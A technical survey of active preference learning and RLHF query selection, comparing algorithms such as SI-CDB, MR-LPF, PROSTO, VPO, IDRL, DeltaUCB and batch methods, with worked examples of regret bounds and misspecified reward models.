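If the combined loss is small, the two rewards are close and the answer is informative. If only $a$ is good, the rewards may differ greatly, which makes the answer less informative. A designer who cares only about the quality of $a$ should therefore still choose a strong opponent.

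Their algorithm, SI-CDB, fits a reward model $\hat r$ to all answers so far and takes the option with the highest estimated reward as $a$. It then searches all options $b$ and all reward functions $r$ that fit the answers nearly as well, and maximises

$$2r(b)-\hat r(b)-2r(a)$$

This choice favours opponents that have a high estimated reward and for which plausible reward functions predict different gaps to $a$. It ensures that the combined loss is at most a weighted sum of two prediction errors for the pair that people compare. The algorithm works with any class of reward functions, whereas earlier methods of removing $\kappa$ from the leading term relied on a known linear form.

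For a linear reward with $d$ features and values between $-B$ and $B$, the regret is, up to logarithms, of order

$$d\sqrt{BT}+d^2B^2\kappa^2$$

Here $\kappa$ no longer multiplies a power of $T$, but it still appears in the second term. For two features and $B=5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is the larger one until $T$ reaches about $10^{20}$. Still, the bound drops below the largest possible loss after about 2.4 billion comparisons, a number that grows as $\kappa^2$ instead of $\kappa^4$. Zhang and colleagues work out only the linear case in detail. Each round also requires an exact search over all options and all plausible reward functions, which takes a lot of computation.

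### Do comparisons need as many answers as scores?

Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of scores needed. For a Matérn kernel, MR-LPF needs about $\epsilon^{-(2+d/\nu)}$ comparisons to find an option that loses to the best one with probability at most $\tfrac12+\epsilon$. With two features and $\nu=2.5$, making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes about 630 times as many comparisons, the same factor as for the best passive plan with scores. The result also closes the gap between comparisons and scores left by Ryzhov's sequential method, but it assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a finite list of options.

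The claim about growth rates holds up, but it is less certain that the rate is the best possible. A learner with two scores can work out which is higher, so comparisons can't be more than twice as efficient as scores with the same noise. But the known lower limit for scores assumes Gaussian noise, while the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise, so Kayal and colleagues call the match informal.

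The constants depend on how noisy the scores would be. Near a tie, one Bradley–Terry comparison is about as informative as a reading of the reward difference with a noise variance of 4. If people's scores contained the same Gumbel noise as their comparisons, the difference between two scores would have a noise variance of 3.3, and a comparison would give about four fifths as much information as a pair of scores. If each score had a noise variance of only 0.01, matching one pair would take 200 comparisons. So the claim is close to literal equality only if people's scores are as noisy as their comparisons.

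Adaptive querying is also more valuable with comparisons than with scores. With scores, a plan fixed in advance attains the best possible rate for excess risk. A fixed plan for comparisons would amount to running MR-LPF's first round for the whole experiment. The rate would stay the same, but the bound on excess risk would be about $\kappa$ times larger, so reaching the same accuracy would take about $\kappa^2$ times as many answers. A few rounds are enough to avoid this extra factor in the long run, which suits designers who collect answers in batches.

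The theorem for MR-LPF assumes that the designer knows the kernel, the norm bound $B$, the constant $\kappa$ and the total number of comparisons before starting. A wrong kernel would invalidate the error bars and could lead the algorithm to permanently eliminate the best option. The regret bound also grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so a continuous space needs a grid.

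### Policies that act over many steps

So far each option has been a single choice. A driving policy makes a sequence of choices, and each one changes the situation for the next. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies this case. An MDP, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and probabilities for the next state. In every episode, the learner runs two policies for $H$ steps from the same starting state, and a person says which run was better. The learner observes every change of state but not the rewards of individual steps, so after $K$ episodes it has $K$ bits about the reward function.

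The PROSTO algorithm fits a reward function for single steps, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model applies to the difference in total reward between the two runs. It explores using random functions instead of GP-UCB's bonus for uncertain options, because the uncertainty here concerns a whole run, and the states a run will pass through aren't known in advance. PROSTO draws two functions from a Gaussian process that varies most where the comparisons provide the least information, and adds one function to each policy's estimated rewards. It then works backwards from the last step to compute which action looks best in each state, and runs the two resulting policies.

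With $\beta=1+2\nu/d$, where $d$ counts the features of state and action together, the regret over $K$ episodes grows like

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}$$

For $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$, $\beta$ is 3.5 and the exponent is

$$1-\frac{2.5^2}{2(3.5)(4.5)}=0.80$$

so the average loss per episode shrinks like $K^{-0.20}$. Reducing it tenfold takes about 110,000 times as many comparisons, compared with 630 times for single choices. Two features are very few for a state and an action. With ten, the exponent is 0.97, and a tenfold reduction takes $10^{30}$ times as many comparisons.

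The bound is also multiplied by $\kappa$. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two ten-step runs can differ by 10, which makes $\kappa$ larger than 22,000. With twenty steps, $\kappa$ is 485 million. The result is still notable because it guarantees that the average loss goes to zero for every Matérn kernel, and the computation grows only polynomially with the number of episodes. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better rate is possible. The only known method for achieving the best rates divides the state space into small regions, which doesn't work when an answer covers a whole run.

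### When optimism explores the wrong thing

Preference training of language models is a bandit problem in which the options are responses to a prompt. Training usually keeps the policy $\pi$ close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training. The objective is

$$J(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy has moved, and $\eta$ sets the penalty for moving. Several algorithms try to explore by being optimistic. When they fit the reward model, they add a bonus for reward functions under which the best achievable $J$ is high.

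Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that training with the simplest form of this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. This is because raising all rewards by the same amount increases the bonus without changing the fit to any answer or the resulting policy. For some other measures of distance from the reference policy, they show that the bonus favours responses that policy already produces often. They propose a corrected bonus that favours rare responses.

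Subtracting the average reward of a fixed calibration policy from the bonus can also block this loophole. The bonus then affects the policy, but *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that it can have the wrong effect. The paper studies VPO, an algorithm that draws both responses of each pair from its current policy. In the paper's example, response $a_0$ earns 1, while $a_1$ and $a_2$ earn 0. The reference policy produces all three equally often, and the calibration policy produces $a_0$ more than half the time.

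With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include $a_0$. The data then contain no information about how $a_0$ compares with the others, so the learner can make the bonus large by assigning a very low reward to $a_0$ and a very high one to $a_1$ or $a_2$. The next policy therefore almost never produces $a_0$, and the learner keeps comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$, which reveals nothing about $a_0$. If the largest reward the model allows is 1 and $\eta=0.05$, then with probability at least 16 percent, VPO loses at least 0.5 in every round from the second to about the 243 millionth.

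Two related algorithms, XPO and SELM, effectively draw the second response from the reference policy, which creates a different problem. Suppose the reference policy produces a response worth 0 in 99.98 percent of cases, and two rare responses are worth 10 and 8. Both rare responses beat the common one almost every time, so the comparisons are again saturated and don't show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 in every round from the second to the 10,000th. This result is much weaker than the one for VPO, and it requires a reference policy that is almost always bad.

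Their remedy resembles POP-BO's choice of opponent. The learner compares a response from its current policy with one from its previous policy, and measures optimism relative to the latest policy. The regret is then of order $T^{(\eta+1)/(\eta+2)}$ and does not depend exponentially on the range of the rewards. For $\eta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.51. The proof covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses.

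That proof treats the responses as unrelated, which seems to be why it avoids $\kappa$. Without a kernel, the learner only has to know that a bad response lost, not how bad it is. For 1,000 responses, a reward range of 10 and $\eta=0$, Li and Yan's bound becomes informative after roughly $10^{12}$ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. MR-LPF's theorem requires more than $10^{21}$ comparisons for the same number of responses, even though MR-LPF can use the similarities between them.

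## Rules for selecting the next query

POP-BO, MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF each pick the next pair by a rule chosen to make a regret proof possible. Other rules rank queries by how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward or improve the final decision. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so most of these rules look only one question ahead.

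Many of the rules need only two numbers for each pair of options, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the reward difference $h=f(x)-f(x')$ given the answers so far. Suppose people answer according to the probit model with a noise variance of 1 per comparison, as in the example with two driving styles. The learner then predicts that $x$ wins with probability $\bar p=\Phi\bigl(\mu/\sqrt{1+s^2}\bigr)$.

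### Spread and optimal design

The simplest rule picks the pair with the largest $s$. With neural reward models, $s$ comes from an ensemble, whose members can differ in the rewards they assign or in the answers they predict. Suppose three reward models put the difference in reward between a pair's two options at 4, 6 and 8. These estimates vary widely, yet each model predicts with more than 99.99 percent certainty that the first option will win. A rule based on the spread in reward would query this pair, and the learner would gain almost no information from the answer. Christiano and colleagues' system measures disagreement about the predicted answer instead, so it would skip the pair.

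Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, divides a whole budget among the possible queries. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison is a vector $z$ of feature differences. A design gives each pair a share $\lambda_z$ of the budget, and the matrix

$$A(\lambda)=\sum_z\lambda_z\,zz^\top$$

measures how much the answers reveal about the weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe the two usual criteria. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights, which means maximising $\det A(\lambda)$. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction:

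$$\min_\lambda\max_z\; z^\top A(\lambda)^{-1}z$$

In the driving example with speed and distance, showing only pairs with equal distances always gives $z=(1,0)$. The determinant is then zero and the distance weight is undetermined, so the design is not optimal under either criterion. Giving a share $\lambda$ of the budget to a pair with $z=(1,-1)$ makes the determinant $\lambda-\lambda^2$, which is largest at $\lambda=1/2$. Both predictions then have the same variance, so the design is also G-optimal. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria always have the same solution in linear models.

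A program that adds one query at a time can use the identity

$$\det(A+zz^\top)=\det(A)\,(1+z^\top A^{-1}z)$$

so the D-optimal choice of the next query is again the one with the largest variance. For scores, this is exactly right. A reading of $h$ with noise variance 1 gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+s^2)$ bits, whatever the mean. A comparison gives less information the further $\mu$ is from zero, and the criteria above ignore this. Weighting each comparison by the slope of the answer curve at its estimated difference corrects much of the error.

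### Volume removal and information gain

Volume removal starts from a belief $b(w)$ over reward functions $w$. An answer $q$ multiplies the belief by $P(q\mid w)$, the probability that a person with reward function $w$ would give it. Before rescaling, the total probability left is $\bar p_q$, the predicted probability of that answer, so the answer has removed $1-\bar p_q$. The rule picks the query that removes the most on average:

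$$\sum_q\bar p_q(1-\bar p_q)=1-\sum_q\bar p_q^{\,2}$$

With two possible answers, this is largest when each has a predicted probability of one half. The rule therefore favors questions whose answers the learner cannot predict, including useless ones such as comparing a drive with itself. Both answers to that question have probability one half under every reward function, so either answer shrinks the belief by half everywhere, and rescaling restores it exactly. The learner gains no information, yet the comparison removes 0.5, the most that any comparison can.

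Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove that such a comparison is always a global optimum of volume removal. Their proof averages the squared probabilities, while the formula they compute squares the averages, but the result holds either way. Volume removal had still worked in earlier robot experiments because the search algorithms got stuck at local optima, which were often better questions than the global optimum.

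Information gain subtracts the part of the unpredictability that is due to the person's own noise:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H\bigl(P(q\mid w)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The predictive entropy $H(\bar p)$ measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. The expected entropy measures how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew the person's reward function. When a drive is compared with itself, both entropies are one bit, so the information gain is zero, the lowest possible value. If half of the plausible reward functions firmly favour one option and the other half firmly favour the other, the predictive entropy is still one bit but the expected entropy is close to zero, so the gain is nearly one bit. Volume removal gives both queries the same value of 0.5.

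Choosing queries by information gain also tends to make the questions easier. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues describe a car whose only information is that its passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. If the car chose questions to split that range in half, it might ask whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which hardly anyone could answer. Such a question has low information gain because the answer would be noisy.

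For a Gaussian process, Bıyık and colleagues, in their work on robot rewards, derive an approximation that needs no sampling. With a noise variance of 1, it is

$$I\approx H(\bar p)-\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+s^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(c+s^2)}\right),\qquad c=\frac{\pi\ln2}{2}\approx1.09$$

(Their paper prints the formula with half this value of $c$. For the two driving styles, that would give 0.41 bits instead of the correct 0.28.)

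The main weakness of information gain is that it gives equal weight to all knowledge about the reward, so a parameter that affects one behaviour in a thousand counts as much as one that affects every behaviour.

### Open signs and large gaps

Zhao and Jun object that D-optimal and G-optimal design consider only the width of each confidence interval and not where it lies. If the interval for a reward difference runs from 1 to 9, the learner already knows which option is better. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower but leaves the order open. Their greedy rule therefore picks the pair whose interval has to shrink the most before it excludes zero. For an estimated difference $\mu$ and a half-width $D$, that amount is

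$$\min(D-\mu,\;D+\mu)=D-|\mu|$$

This matters a great deal in their example of 100 unrelated pairs, where the true difference is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule based only on width treats all pairs alike, so each gets as many queries as the hardest one needs, for a total on the order of $100/0.1^2=10{,}000$ answers. The greedy rule stops querying a pair once the sign of its difference is clear, so it needs about $100+1/0.1^2=200$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

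Zhao and Jun also present an algorithm that plans its queries in rounds. The main term in its bound on the number of answers it needs is within a constant of the lowest possible, though the constant grows with the largest reward difference. At the end, the algorithm collects a fresh answer to every query it has made, because its confidence bound doesn't cover queries chosen using earlier answers.

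The greedy rule's weakness is that it can spend many queries on near-ties. If the last difference were 0.01 instead of 0.1, that pair alone would take about 10,000 answers, and getting it wrong would lower the reward by only 0.01. The rule makes sense for Zhao and Jun's aim, which is to rank every pair correctly. They leave open how much such accuracy improves a language model trained on the result.

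*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) goes in nearly the opposite direction. It starts from double Thompson sampling, a rule from the dueling bandits literature that draws two complete reward functions from the posterior and compares the best option under one with the best under the other. Options that might be the best come up often, which keeps regret low. But once the learner is fairly sure of the best option, the two draws usually agree. If A's estimated lead over B is 3, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the draws favour different options only 1.2 percent of the time. Otherwise, the learner has to draw again or compare an option with itself.

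Double reversed Thompson sampling, or DRTS, takes the best option under one draw and the worst option under the other. In the same example, it compares A with B 98.8 percent of the time. Melikidze and colleagues' other rule, DeltaUCB, involves no random draws. It picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap:

$$\max_{x,x'}\;\bigl[m(x)+\beta\sigma(x)\bigr]-\bigl[m(x')-\beta\sigma(x')\bigr]$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each option's reward across an ensemble, and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. Both rules build on the hypothesis that a language model learns more from a large difference in quality between two responses than from the quality of either.

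DeltaUCB adds the separate error bars for the two options' rewards instead of using the uncertainty in their difference. In the earlier ensemble, all three members predict a reward for A that is exactly 1 higher than for B, but the optimistic gap with $\beta=1$ is 6.7 because their predictions of each option's own reward vary.

### Four pairs and five rules

The rules differ most clearly on pairs that vary in both $\mu$ and $s$. The table compares them on a near-tie, an open pair, a likely win and a sure win. Confidence intervals extend two standard deviations to each side. DeltaUCB uses $\beta=2$ and the standard deviation of the difference instead of the two separate standard deviations. Each rule's pick is in bold.

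| Pair ($\mu$, $s$) | Largest spread | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Zhao and Jun | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | **0.500** | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Open pair (0.3, 1) | 1.0 | 0.486 | **0.27** | **1.7** | 2.3 |
| Likely win (3, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.053 | 0.07 | −0.6 | 5.4 |
| Sure win (6, 1.5) | **1.5** | 0.001 | 0.003 | −3.0 | **9.0** |

Volume removal picks the near-tie because its answer is the hardest to predict. But the two options are already known to be about equally good, so the answer would be almost pure noise.

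The sure win is the pair with the most uncertain reward difference, but it also has the most predictable answer, with about one chance in 2,300 of an upset. Comparing the pair therefore yields only 0.003 bits of information. If people could score the reward difference with the same noise, the pair would yield 0.85 bits, more than any other. The largest-spread rule picks the sure win because it treats a comparison as if it were a score.

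In the open pair, the learner doesn't know which option is better, but the person probably does. Information gain and Zhao and Jun's rule both pick this pair, and the choice doesn't depend much on the width of the intervals. For 100 distinct pairs and an allowed failure probability of 5 percent, the theorem that Zhao and Jun use gives intervals of about seven standard deviations to each side. The open pair still ranks first at that width, and the sure win overtakes it only when the intervals extend more than eleven standard deviations to each side.

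DeltaUCB also picks the sure win, and would still pick it if the learner knew that the difference was exactly 6. The largest-spread rule would then drop the pair, because the difference would no longer be uncertain.

A comparison whose answer is nearly certain can still be useful to Melikidze and colleagues because they use the pairs as training examples. They mostly train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on compared responses without fitting a separate reward model. The training uses both texts, and the answer only determines which of them to make more likely. An earlier method based on the same hypothesis collects no answers. It pairs the responses of a large and a small model from one family and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

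Zhao and Jun have two fixed responses per prompt and choose which prompts to ask people about, while Melikidze and colleagues ask about every prompt and choose two of 30 responses, each from a different language model.

These differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because DeltaUCB's pairs also produced the best reward model in Melikidze and colleagues' main test, while double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs. One possible reason is that Melikidze and colleagues trained the final reward model separately from the network that chose the pairs, so a pair whose preference label that network could already predict may still have improved the final model. The labels also came from a language model, and its labels for near-ties may not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

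### Asking only about plausible policies

If the learner only has to find a good policy, much of the uncertainty about the reward is harmless. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person in a small maze. The maze contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has four moves, more food is always better, and it can ask the person to rate any item. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one then reaches the apple and the other the corn. The difference in their total reward is therefore

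$$\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2)=\hat r(\text{apple})-\hat r(\text{corn})$$

Under a rule for learning the whole reward function, the robot asks about all four items. It only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, which takes two queries instead of four.

Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), first builds a set of plausibly optimal policies. It draws reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy for each one. Every query then takes two steps:

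1. Find the two candidate policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
2. Choose the query whose answer is expected to reveal the most about that difference.

With a Gaussian process and scores, both steps need only variances. Let $v$ list how much more often $\pi_1$ visits each state than $\pi_2$ does, and let $\Sigma$ be the posterior covariance of the rewards. The variance of the difference in total reward is $v^\top\Sigma v$, and a score of state $q$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ lowers it by

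$$\frac{\bigl(v^\top\Sigma\,e_q\bigr)^2}{\Sigma_{qq}+\sigma^2}$$

where $e_q$ has a one for state $q$ and zeros elsewhere. If the four ratings are independent with variance 1 and the person makes no errors, the variance starts at 2. A rating of the apple lowers it to 1 and a rating of the corn then lowers it to 0, while ratings of the cherry and the pear leave it unchanged.

Lindner and colleagues decided against maximising the information about which policy is optimal, because this requires a distribution over all possible policies and would use queries to tell apart policies that are almost equally good. IDRL's weakness is its reliance on a set of candidate policies. If no candidate goes near the pear, the robot won't ask about pears, even if a policy outside the set would collect several. Training the candidates also takes a lot of computation, so the version for deep networks keeps a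 fixed set of policies and updates them at intervals.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related rule by Wilde and colleagues. The rule looks for two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lead to poor behaviour, then shows the person the best behaviour under each. This requires a fast way to find the best behaviour for any reward function, which is often unavailable.

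Ellis and colleagues' own rule lets the designer specify what counts as knowing the reward well enough. The designer supplies a function $f(w,w')$ that is high when two reward functions amount to the same thing for the task at hand. The rule picks the query after which two random draws from the posterior should agree best. Written in terms of draws from the current belief, it maximises

$$\sum_q\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\bigl[P(q\mid w)\,P(q\mid w')\,f(w,w')\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[P(q\mid w)\bigr]}$$

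The formula follows from Bayes' rule, and it saves the program from sampling a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible query.

In the food example, suppose the person prefers either apples or corn, and either likes or dislikes pears, with all four combinations equally likely. Let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions lead to the same best route and 0 otherwise. Before any question, the expected agreement is one half. Asking "apple or corn?" raises it to 1, while asking about pears leaves it at one half, although both questions have an information gain of one bit.

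Information gain is a special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability of $w$. Other choices of $f$ compare how two reward functions rank a list of behaviours or predict a list of answers. The list can come from the setting where the reward model will be used. One experiment used queries about the movements of one type of robot arm to learn a reward for another type.

The designer's choice of $f$ then becomes another part of the specification, and a list that omits an important situation leads to the wrong questions. Matching $f$ to the final measure doesn't always work best. In an experiment on text quality, a version that compared predicted answers did better than the version built for the ranking measure, even on that measure. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because the method looked only one question ahead.

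### The value of a better decision

The knowledge gradient measures a query by how much the answer should improve the learner's choice. If the learner had to stop now, it would choose the option with the highest posterior mean. The knowledge gradient is the expected rise in that highest mean:

$$\mathrm{KG}(x_1,x_2)=\sum_q\bar p_q\,\max_x\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid q]\;-\;\max_x\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$$

Researchers had only approximated the knowledge gradient for comparisons. Wu and Gardner (2026) show in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* that it has an exact solution under the probit model, because the mean of the skewed posterior has the closed form that Ryzhov's sequential method uses for its updates. The result is still only as accurate as the Gaussian approximation to the earlier answers.

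For the two driving styles, the winner's mean rises from 0 to 0.28 whichever style wins, so the knowledge gradient of the comparison is 0.28. The usual approximation, EUBO, is the expected reward of the better of the two options, $\mathbb{E}[\max\{f(x_1),f(x_2)\}]$, which here is 0.40. It is higher because it assumes that the person always recognises the better option. (Wu and Gardner call EUBO a lower bound on the exact rule when answers are noisy, but this example shows that it can be higher.)

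In simulations on standard test functions, the exact rule beat EUBO on most problems. Wu and Gardner also show a case where it did slightly worse, ending 0.0191 short of the best value after 50 queries, compared with 0.0182 for EUBO. The exact rule's model of the person was wrong in this case. It assumed a noise variance of 1, although the simulated answers contained no noise, and so it avoided comparing options that were close together.

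A larger problem is that the rule looks only one question ahead. If the two options in each pair in the table were the only candidates, the knowledge gradient would be 0.15 for the open pair, 0.004 for the near-tie, and exactly zero for both the likely win and the sure win. If the favourite in the likely win loses once, its expected lead falls from 3 to 0.88, so the learner would still choose it. Several losses in a row could change the decision, but the rule accounts only for the next answer.

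### Designs tied to the final policy

The knowledge gradient assumes that the learner will choose a single option. A language model instead gives each response a probability, and training balances reward against distance from the reference policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, June 2026) derives a design for this case. Its premise is that generating responses is cheap and human answers are expensive. Eight responses to a prompt give 28 pairs to choose from, while two give only one. People usually label such data in large batches, so the design fixes all the queries in advance.

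Suppose the policy has parameters $\theta$, and DPO estimates them from $n$ comparisons. Han and colleagues first show that the loss in the training objective is roughly a weighted square of the error in the parameters:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\approx(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top I(\theta^*)\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$$

The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction of $\theta$ changes what the policy does. The error itself depends on the design $D$ through a matrix $\Sigma_D$, which measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction. Combining the two, the loss is of order

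$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\bigr)$$

with a pseudoinverse if some directions have no effect on any comparison. Han and colleagues prove that DPO achieves this rate once $n$ is large enough, and that no other method of estimation can improve on it by more than a constant.

To see how this differs from D-optimal design, suppose there are two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and each comparison is informative about only one of them. The policy is 100 times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$. D-optimal design splits the budget equally, which makes the trace $100/0.5+1/0.5=202$. The trace is smallest when the shares are proportional to the square roots of the sensitivities. Parameter $a$ then gets 10/11 of the queries and the trace falls to 121, so reaching the same loss takes 40 percent fewer comparisons.

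The ideal design depends on $\theta^*$, which is unknown before querying. Han and colleagues use the parameters of the reference policy instead, because the penalty keeps the final policy near it. They prove that this substitution makes the design worse by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the two policies are. In their synthetic tests, the practical design performed almost as well as the ideal one.

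The matrix $\Sigma_D$ doesn't include the slope of the logistic curve, so the criterion treats a lopsided comparison as if it were as informative as a close one. The difference appears only in the proof's constants. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the slope varies by a factor of about 5,500, so designs with the same trace could perform very differently. Bhatia and colleagues' plan, which repeats eigendirections, also aims at the final policy but avoids this problem because it uses scores rather than comparisons.

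### Batches

Choosing one query at a time makes people wait while the program computes, and only one person can answer at a time. A batch of queries avoids both problems, but the program has to choose the later queries without seeing the answers to the earlier ones. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) compares five ways of choosing a batch. Checking every possible batch is impractical, since there are more than $10^{16}$ ways to choose ten queries from 200.

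Taking the ten queries with the highest information gain is fast but wasteful, because near-copies of the best question also score highly. The other methods start from the 200 most informative queries and spread the choice out:

- Medoid selection sorts the queries into ten clusters and takes the most central one from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same using only queries on the outer edge of the set.
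- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the less informative one.
- The last method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours diverse ones.

In this last method, a batch gets a high value if its queries are both informative and different from each other. For two queries with information gains $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a similarity of $S$ between 0 and 1, the value is

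$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-S^2)$$

Suppose two queries each give 0.27 bits and have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, while a third gives 0.20 bits and has a similarity of 0.1 to both. Pairing the third query with either of the first two scores more than five times as high as pairing the first two. The program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the query that raises the score the most.

The determinantal method learned fastest on four of the five simulated tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth. Taking the top ten was the worst method overall. In the four tasks that allowed a comparison, selecting queries one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds per query, while every batch method took less than four seconds. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference arose because the single-query program searched a continuous space of movements, while the batch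 methods chose from a ready-made list of 500,000 pairs.

Early answers change the estimate most, so Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later. The rounds of MR-LPF grow similarly.

### What a question costs

Some rules need far more computation than others. Estimating information gain with 1,000 sampled reward functions on a list of 500,000 pairs requires calculating 500 million answer probabilities. Volume removal takes about as long, so it has no speed advantage to offset its flaw. Ellis and colleagues' rule also compares the sampled reward functions with each other, and IDRL trains a set of policies. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule and DeltaUCB need only an estimate and an error bar for each option or pair. But Melikidze and colleagues' method first generates 30 responses to every prompt.

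The rule can directly include the burden on the person answering. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues subtract a penalty $c(Q)$ from the information gain of each question $Q$, based for example on how long it takes to answer or how similar it is to earlier questions. They prove that, in expectation, the program should stop when no remaining question has a gain above its penalty. If every question has a penalty of 0.1 bits, only the open pair in the table is worth asking about. The designer still has to choose how to convert the person's time into bits.

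They also argue that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is given, but the robot can choose better questions if it has already seen the demonstrations. The proof is sound for a single question, but for a series it assumes that picking the best question each time produces the most informative series, which isn't guaranteed.

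In terms of information gain, a question is easy when the difference between the two rewards is large compared with the noise. People also find questions hard for other reasons, such as long videos or drives that differ in many ways at once. A rule can account for these only if its cost or answer model includes them. Zhao and Jun's rule makes questions harder over time because it drops pairs with a clear winner and keeps the close calls. If people guess on or skip close calls, the later answers will be less informative than the rule assumes.

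## Proofs about wrong reward models and wrong models of people

The proofs so far assume that the kernel can express the true reward and that people answer according to a known formula. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, and the final policy may also do things unlike anything people have judged. Collecting more answers of the same kind fixes none of these problems. When the model is wrong, the choice of queries also determines which wrong reward the learner ends up with.

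### How queries select a wrong reward

Suppose a designer numbers three driving styles by assertiveness, $x=0$, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5. The designer fits the linear model $r=wx$, in which reward rises with assertiveness, falls with it, or is zero for every style. No value of $w$ gives the middle style a higher reward than both of the others.

If people compare only styles 0 and 1, they prefer style 1 in 73 percent of comparisons. The fitted weight is $w=1$, so the learner picks style 2 and loses 0.5. If people compare only styles 1 and 2, they prefer style 2 in 38 percent of comparisons, which gives $w=-0.5$. The learner then picks style 0 and loses 1, the most it could lose. In both cases the fitted model matches the preference rate exactly, so testing it on new comparisons of the same two styles would not reveal the error.

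Mixing the two pairs doesn't solve the problem. The fitted weight is positive if the first pair gets more than about 35 percent of the queries, and negative if it gets less. A million answers would determine the weight almost exactly, but the loss would still be either 0.5 or 1, depending on how the queries were split. Scores happen to be safer here, because scoring styles 1 and 2 in any mixture gives a weight between 0.25 and 1, and the learner picks style 2. Adding a squared term to the model would fix the problem if people compare both pairs.

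### Rewards outside the kernel's space

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, measure how wrong a kernel is by a single number $\epsilon$. They assume that some function $\tilde f$ in the RKHS, with norm at most $B$, stays close to the true reward $f^*$ at every option:

$$|\tilde f(x)-f^*(x)|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all } x$$

In the example, the closest linear function is $0.5x$, and $\epsilon=0.5$.

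With a squared exponential kernel, a designer can make $\epsilon$ as small as they like for any continuous reward by allowing a large enough norm bound $B$, though this also raises the regret bound. A reward that jumps can't be approximated this closely. If the reward for clipping the cyclist in the earlier example is 10 lower than for narrowly missing, every continuous function of the car's path is off by at least 5 somewhere near the point of contact.

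The usual error bars don't account for $\epsilon$. Suppose people score style 1 a hundred times, the scores average 1 with a noise variance of 0.5, and the prior variance of $w$ is 1. The linear model then predicts a reward of 1.99 for style 2, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The true reward is 0.5, more than ten standard deviations below the prediction.

Bogunovic and Krause prove that after $t$ scores, misspecification shifts a prediction by at most

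$$\epsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\;\sigma_t(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the fit. For style 2 this comes to 1.0, which covers the gap between the prediction of 1.99 and $\tilde f(2)=1$. The remaining gap of 0.5 is $\epsilon$ itself. Their algorithm EC-GP-UCB widens the error bars of GP-UCB by this amount, and its cumulative regret is of order

$$\Gamma(T)\sqrt T+\epsilon\,T\sqrt{\Gamma(T)}$$

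where $\Gamma(T)$ is the maximum information gain. The first term is the ordinary bound for GP-UCB. The second grows at least in proportion to $T$, so the bound on the average loss per round never goes to zero.

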